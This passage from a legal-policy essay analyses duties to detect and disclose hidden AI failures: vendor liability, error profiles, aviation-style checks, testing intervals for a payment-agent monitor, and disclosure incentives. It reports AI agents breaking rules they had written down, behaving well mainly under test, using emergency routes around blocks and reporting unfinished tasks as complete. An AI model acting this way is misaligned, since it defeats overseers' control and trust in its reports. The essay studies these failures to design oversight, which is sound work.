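Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026), in *When the Tool Breaks*, point out that Thomson Reuters was not a party to any proceeding over the fabricated quotations, although it had marketed CoCounsel as reliable. They argue that a company in this position should be strictly liable if it chose a design that can fabricate text when it could feasibly have used one that cannot. They would also allow claims that it broke its marketing promises or failed to warn lawyers about known error rates. In their view, a lawyer's failure to check should reduce the compensation but not end the claim. They predict a verdict against a vendor on similar facts within five years.

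The design argument is fairly strong for the quotations. Ordinary software can compare each one with the text of the case and mark any that do not match, and a legal publisher already has the texts. The argument is weaker for the misstatement about *Washington*, because detecting it requires interpreting the court's decision. A tool that confirmed every quotation might even make lawyers less likely to notice such an error.

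Howe's loss was also purely financial, which negligence and product liability law usually do not compensate. Ramakrishnan would extend developers' duties to cover AI agents that commit the equivalent of fraud, but only if the victim reasonably relied on them. That condition would be hard for Howe to meet, because the court had just held that he should have checked. A claim that the publisher broke a specific promise about reliability would be more realistic. The EU's directive would not help a lawyer in his position, since a lost fee is neither an injury nor damage to property.

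## What should a duty to surface hidden AI failures require, and of whom?

The court that refused to pay Steven Howe was not deciding what the seller of his AI tool should have done. A duty set in advance can give each task to whoever is best placed to do it, which for hidden AI failures will often be the developer.

### Who is best placed to act?

The developer knows most about how the system was built and tested, and it can often deal with a problem more cheaply than its customers can. In the triage example, the check for missing laboratory results cost $300,000 to build and served 200 hospitals, or $1,500 per hospital. If each hospital had to build its own for $20,000, the total would be $4 million. A developer can also spot patterns across its customers.

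But the deployer holds the records of outcomes and controls the local connections. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that those records may reveal failures the developer's tests did not anticipate. A duty on the developer alone would not have covered the scans that never reached the lung-clot tool.

Users should have the smallest share, which is to respond to clear signals and look up what they can, such as a citation.

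A developer that publishes a model's weights may never learn who runs the model. If another company builds a hospital product with it, that company is better placed to do most of the developer's tasks, although the original developer could still publish its test results.

### Why companies may not volunteer the information

A principal-agent problem arises when one party relies on another whose effort it cannot easily observe, as a car owner relies on a mechanic. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) applies this idea to AI systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to interview or lend to, and treats both developers and deployers as agents of the public. A company that discloses its errors risks lawsuits, embarrassment and lost sales, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

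Companies may therefore invest too little in quality that nobody can see, and too much in preventing errors they will be blamed for. A lender notices when a borrower defaults but never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it has little reason to reduce mistaken rejections. The applicants cannot see these errors either.

Automating the decision does not solve this. Amazon built a tool to screen job applications, ostensibly to make hiring less biased. It trained the tool on its past hiring, and the tool put women at a disadvantage. The tool's designers, rather than the people reading applications, now made the choices that mattered.

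Cofone and Strandburg would require designers to calculate an "error profile" and give it to deployers, and would require deployers to obtain and disclose it. The profile shows how often the system wrongly grants something and how often it wrongly refuses it, for the whole population and for important groups. Deployers would also have to disclose how favourable and unfavourable decisions are distributed across groups.

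A system with 90% overall accuracy could be 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another. Under the proposal, a gap this large would create a presumption that the company should disclose more, which it could rebut by justifying the gap. Some imbalances are easy to justify. For example, a food-aid agency may reasonably prefer helping a few families who do not qualify to turning away families who do.

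Error profiles work best for yes-or-no decisions. For systems that write text or carry out tasks, Cofone and Strandburg suggest equivalents such as accuracy audits or measures of whether errors lean in one direction. For an agent, a useful measure would be the share of unfinished tasks it reports as complete.

The proposal gives developers and deployers different jobs and would give buyers information that many now lack. But an error profile describes past performance, so each one needs a date and regular updates. A profile calculated before the sepsis tool went into use would have been accurate at first but misleading within two years.

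### From aircraft to AI

The FAA's approach to latent failures goes further by covering what happens while the equipment is in use. The table adapts the FAA's steps, in order, into tasks for AI companies and their customers.

| Step | What the developer would do | What the deployer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the failure if practical | Make the tool withhold its score when essential data are missing | Refuse an agent any permission it does not need |
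| Shorten the detection interval | Compare results across customers and rerun the same tests after every update | Compare outputs with outcomes and count cases that never reached the tool |
| Signal it to someone able to act | Provide a signal that does not depend on the model that may have failed | Name a person who will receive the signal and can stop the system |
| Set mandatory checks | Specify the test, how often to run it and what counts as failing | Run the test on time and keep the results |
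| Report what turns up later | Tell every affected deployer | Tell the developer, even if nobody was hurt |

An aircraft designer can sometimes remove a failure by removing a part, but nobody knows how to remove every plausible wrong answer from a language model, and training that corrects one fault may introduce another. A developer can usually prevent more failures by changing the software around the model. For example, a legal tool can copy quotations from the publisher's database so that the model never has to generate them.

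The time it takes to learn the correct answer limits how much anyone can shorten the detection interval. Until the answer is known, a hospital has only indirect signs of failure, such as a rise in missing data.

Who should be warned depends on the failure. When a laboratory connection breaks, the nurse needs to know at once that the score is unreliable, and the IT department needs to know so it can repair the connection. A warning that accuracy is slowly declining is more useful to an analyst who can investigate it than to a nurse attending to one patient. Sending both warnings to everyone would add to alarm fatigue.

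Mandatory checks are harder to apply to AI. The FAA's formula uses a known failure rate to set the interval between checks, but developers rarely know how often an AI system develops a hidden fault. The rate can also change with use, for example if a hospital buys a new scanner or staff start using a chatbot for questions nobody tested. Deployers should therefore run checks both at fixed intervals and after any event likely to change the system's performance, such as an update, a new data source or a new group of users.

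AI failures also need a different reporting threshold from aircraft failures. A failed aircraft brake is unusual enough to report, but a busy chatbot may give hundreds of wrong answers a day, and reporting them all would bury the important ones. It would make more sense to report a pattern of errors, a safeguard that stopped working or a loss of input data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes gaps between frameworks in how they define, monitor and report incidents, and offers a common reporting template as a starting point.

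*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes requiring more of developers than the aviation sequence does. It argues that companies offering AI assistants should owe users duties like those of a trustee, who must act in someone else's interest. Developers would have to look for harmful patterns in long-term use that users cannot see in themselves, and tell users about significant changes to the model or its memory. Telling users about changes takes little effort and would help them trace new errors. Looking for patterns is harder to justify in every case, because the developer might have to examine people's private conversations.

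### How often should someone test the monitor?

Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent to make payments, and a separate software monitor blocks any payment that looks wrong. The monitor silently stops working about once every 2,000 hours. Whoever tests it and finds that it has failed repairs it immediately.

Under the formula used for aircraft parts, the monitor is out of action, on average, for a fraction of the time equal to the hours between tests divided by twice 2,000. Weekly tests are 168 hours apart, so that fraction is 168/4,000, or 4.2%.

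| Time between tests | Monitor out of action, on average | Serious errors missed out of 100, if a working monitor catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 4.2% | 13.8 |
| One day | 0.6% | 10.5 |
| Four hours | 0.1% | 10.1 |

Moving from weekly to daily tests prevents about three missed errors in every 100. Testing every four hours prevents less than half an error more, because nearly all the remaining missed errors are ones that a working monitor fails to recognise. The firm would then gain more by asking for a better monitor than for more frequent tests. A regulator that copied the FAA's limit, allowing a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has failed just before each check, would require a test every two hours, and the extra tests would prevent even fewer missed errors.

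In a simple version of the test, software sends the monitor a fake payment that it should block and raises an alarm if the payment gets through. The alarm should also sound if no test has run, since the testing software can fail silently too. A successful test shows only that the monitor is running and can recognise that one payment. To check that the monitor still catches 90% of errors, the firm needs to test it with a more varied set of fake payments from time to time.

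The 2,000-hour figure is the weakest part of the calculation. If a developer has run its monitor for 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks) without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one failure in about 670 hours. With weekly tests, the monitor would then be out of action about 12% of the time. A developer that collected test results from 100 customers would have 200,000 hours of data from the same 12 weeks and could estimate the rate much better. This is a good reason to require deployers to share their test results and to make the developer set the interval between tests.

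The calculation also assumes that the monitor fails independently of the agent. Suppose the agent makes 100 serious errors in a normal year, and a working monitor would catch them all. With weekly tests, about 4 errors a year would occur while the monitor was down. But if half of the monitor's failures came from software updates that also made the agent err ten times as often until somebody found the problem, about 23 errors would get through. Daily tests would cut this to about 3, and a test right after each update could prevent most of those.

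Aircraft engineers also worry about one fault causing several failures, but an AI developer can send the same faulty update to every customer in an afternoon. A second AI model may be a poor backup if it comes from the same developer and has the same weaknesses. Developers should therefore release updates to a few customers first and keep the previous version ready to restore.

### Should the model have to stop and say so?

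A duty could also apply to how developers train their models to behave. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for MAI, its own family of models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, stay within what people have authorised, and not bypass restrictions or hide traces of their actions from human auditors. Customers can adjust a model's behaviour but cannot override these requirements.

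Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task if it could finish it only by breaking one of the rulebook's rules. This would replace a hidden failure with a visible one. A manager may not notice that an agent paid an invoice without the required second signature, but will eventually notice that the invoice is unpaid.

The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that any violation of the code would count as a failure. Otherwise, a company that measures only completed tasks will prefer an agent that breaks rules to complete more of them. Suppose one agent completes 95 tasks out of 100 but breaks a rule in 15 of them, while another completes 82 without breaking any and stops on the rest. The first looks better by 13 tasks, but if violations count as failures, its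 score falls to 80, below the second agent's 82.

A useful rule would require an agent that stops partway through a task to report that it stopped, why, what it had already changed and what remained undone. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a planned Microsoft test of whether a model told to stop a file transfer does so without undoing the completed steps on its own initiative. If 400 of 1,000 files have already moved, the user needs to know which ones. Another planned test covers false reassurance.

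Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code, but it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The examples published with the planned tests are conversations generated by one of Microsoft's own models, so they reveal little about long tasks in real offices. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft also asked the public which parts of the code are too loosely worded to evaluate. This is a sensible question because a regulator could not enforce a rule that nobody can test.

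A written rule also seems unlikely to be enough, since agents in the simulated offices of *Unfinished-Bench* often broke rules they had written down themselves. Training may work better, but the model may still behave well mainly in tests. And a model can stop only for problems it notices, so it would not stop for an invented court case that it treats as real.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that permission for an action be decided outside the model. For example, the model proposes a payment, and separate software decides whether to allow it. If the software requires a second signature, a payment without one cannot go through, whatever the model does. The software must also cover any emergency route, or agents may use that route to get around the block.

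Deployers should also give the agent someone to report to when it stops. They should not instruct it to keep going until the task is complete, because that instruction encourages violations.

### Secrets, gaming and security

A developer may object that its error rates are trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg reply that error rates show how well a tool works, not how to build one. A competitor that learned how many sepsis cases a tool misses would still have to develop its own tool. They add that government-required disclosure is never an unlawful misappropriation of a trade secret, so the question is whether disclosure would discourage useful innovation. If it might, the developer can show the sensitive details to an independent auditor or an expert agency and publish only the results.

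People might also use the information to game a system. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish gaming, which gets people a benefit they do not deserve, from correcting an error that would have denied them a benefit they do deserve. A job applicant who invents work experience is gaming the hiring tool, while an applicant who removes signs of her gender because the tool wrongly counts them against her is correcting its error.

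They argue that gaming is rarely a good reason for secrecy if a tool is very accurate, because it usually measures things that people cannot easily fake. It is also a poor reason if the tool is very inaccurate, because there is little accuracy to protect. Secrecy is easier to defend for tools in between, but the company should still explain why it expects disclosure to lead to more gaming than error correction. This argument is convincing for published error rates, but less so for a detailed list of the situations in which a tool fails.

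A public list of known failures could help criminals. If a bank's monitor misses fraudulent payments that arrive in a particular format, thieves who learn this could use that format to avoid detection. But the bank cannot protect itself if the developer tells nobody. The developer can tell its customers privately, give them time to install a fix and then publish the details, as software companies often do with security flaws. There should be a deadline for publishing, or a developer could use secrecy to avoid ever admitting the fault.

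### Cost, blame and false reassurance

Small deployers have a fair complaint about cost. A clinic with five confirmed sepsis cases a month would also need more than four years to collect the 250 cases required to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. A larger budget would not shorten that time, so a law should not require the clinic to monitor accuracy on its own. It could require the clinic to send outcomes to the developer and respond to alarms, and require the developer to analyze the outcomes. Cofone and Strandburg argue that developers can bear this burden because they already hold the test data and know how to measure performance. They would accept approximate error rates if the developer also disclosed how it calculated them.

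Developers will still pass their costs on to customers through prices. For a tool that suggests meeting times, the full sequence of checks would cost more than the errors do. The duty should therefore depend on how much harm a hidden failure could cause.

Ramakrishnan's objection, that liability discourages companies from looking for faults, is more troubling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that this already happens in cyber insurance, where companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide the findings of investigations. A duty to disclose only what the developer knows would make the problem worse.

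The best reply is to require companies to look for failures as well. Cofone and Strandburg would count a missing error profile against a company, because they treat being able to produce one for an important system as a minimum standard. Similarly, in American product law, the Third Restatement treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so ignorance is a weak defence for a company that chose not to test.

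Disclosure can also shift blame to the recipient. A developer might list forty limitations in a manual and then argue that the hospital accepted them all. To prevent this, the law could let a disclosure count in the developer's favour only if the recipient could realistically have acted on it. For example, a warning that an AI tool fills in missing blood results would count only if the hospital could see when results were missing.

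Finally, a system with indicators, logs and a human reviewer may look safer than it is. Kasneci and Kasneci call purely nominal review "fictional human oversight". Approval records cannot show whether review is nominal. A reviewer might approve 99% of an AI tool's work because the tool is excellent or because they are not reading the work.

Organisations can test human review by planting known errors. If a hospital slips 20 into a month's work and reviewers catch six, it has evidence that human review catches roughly 30% of errors like those, and it should not tell patients or regulators simply that a doctor checks everything. Kasneci and Kasneci also suggest recording the average time to detection, naming one person responsible for the whole system's safety, and deciding in advance what level of failure will make the organisation withdraw the system. These measures do not remove the risk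 of false reassurance, but they help an organisation discover when its safeguards are not working.

### Courts, statutes, standards or contracts?

Courts can already hold developers responsible after an injury, and they can consider details that no legislature foresaw. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts map how an AI system interacted with its developer, any company that adapted it, its deployer and its user, and then divide responsibility among them. Courts would treat the system's safety features as evidence of how much care each party took. For a hidden failure, a court could ask who omitted, disabled or ignored the alarm.

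But liability is a poor way to set a checking schedule, and it has little effect on a company that could not pay a judgment. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) makes the point about inability to pay in discussing start-ups that sell AI legal help. A company with $2 million in assets has no more to lose from a $20 million judgment than from a $2 million one. The paper also warns that courts often use industry custom to judge whether a company was careful, which discourages innovation. Custom is a particularly bad guide to hidden failures, because if no developer installs a monitor, not having one looks normal.

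A statute can require checks before anyone is hurt and specify who must tell whom. Its reach depends on how legislators define the systems and incidents it covers. South Korean guidelines, described in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), ask financial companies to report actual or potential AI incidents that could threaten the wider financial system. This is a sensible approach to latent failures, but the guidelines are voluntary and cover only one industry. It is uncertain whether binding laws do better. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely examined whether real AI incidents trigger the duties regulators wrote for them.

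Technical standards are better suited than statutes to details such as test methods and intervals, and experts can revise them more easily than legislatures can amend laws. But standards can take years to agree on, as they have in the EU, and companies may ignore them unless a law or a customer requires compliance. The companies that must follow a standard often help write it, so a regulator should have its own experts check that the required tests would find real failures.

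Contracts can take effect immediately. A hospital group could require its supplier to announce updates, share error rates and keep logs. But the developer usually writes the contract and may use it to assign work to the customer. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* told customers to implement meaningful human oversight where appropriate, which is reasonable if they have the information to oversee the system. A later version, the Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, binds all business customers of Microsoft's enterprise AI services. Suppliers of AI legal services also often use contracts to limit their liability. A patient has no say in the contract between a hospital and a developer.

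A statute therefore seems the best place for the basic duty, with standards for the technical details and contracts for local arrangements such as who sends which data. Courts would still decide compensation. A small clinic could then rely on the statute for protections it could never negotiate.

Legislators could reduce the fine for developers that disclose faults promptly. Suppose a developer finds a fault that has a 30% chance of coming to light if it says nothing, and the fine for hiding it is $10 million. Hiding the fault then costs $3 million on average, so if the fine for admitting it is $5 million, the developer saves money on average by hiding it. Cutting the fine for prompt disclosure to $2 million would make disclosure cheaper than hiding. Raising the fine for concealment to $20 million would also work, because hiding the fault would then cost $6 million on average. Neither change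 gives the developer a reason to look for faults, so the law would still need to require testing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this kind of protection for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them quickly and correct them. It would exclude certain serious cases and cases of bad faith. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against granting blanket immunity to any company with a safety certificate. A certificate shows that a product met a standard on a particular day, and a monitor can stop working the next day. Any protection should also cover only fines, because an injured patient needs compensation no matter how quickly the developer disclosed the problem.

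Outside researchers need protection too, since they sometimes find faults that the developer missed or preferred not to look for. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes safe-harbour rules that protect security researchers from legal action when they report weaknesses responsibly. If such rules also covered other AI faults, a researcher who discovered that a medical tool ignores missing data could tell the developer without first hiring a lawyer. Letting the researcher inform the regulator as well would make it harder for the developer to keep the fault from the hospitals that use the tool.
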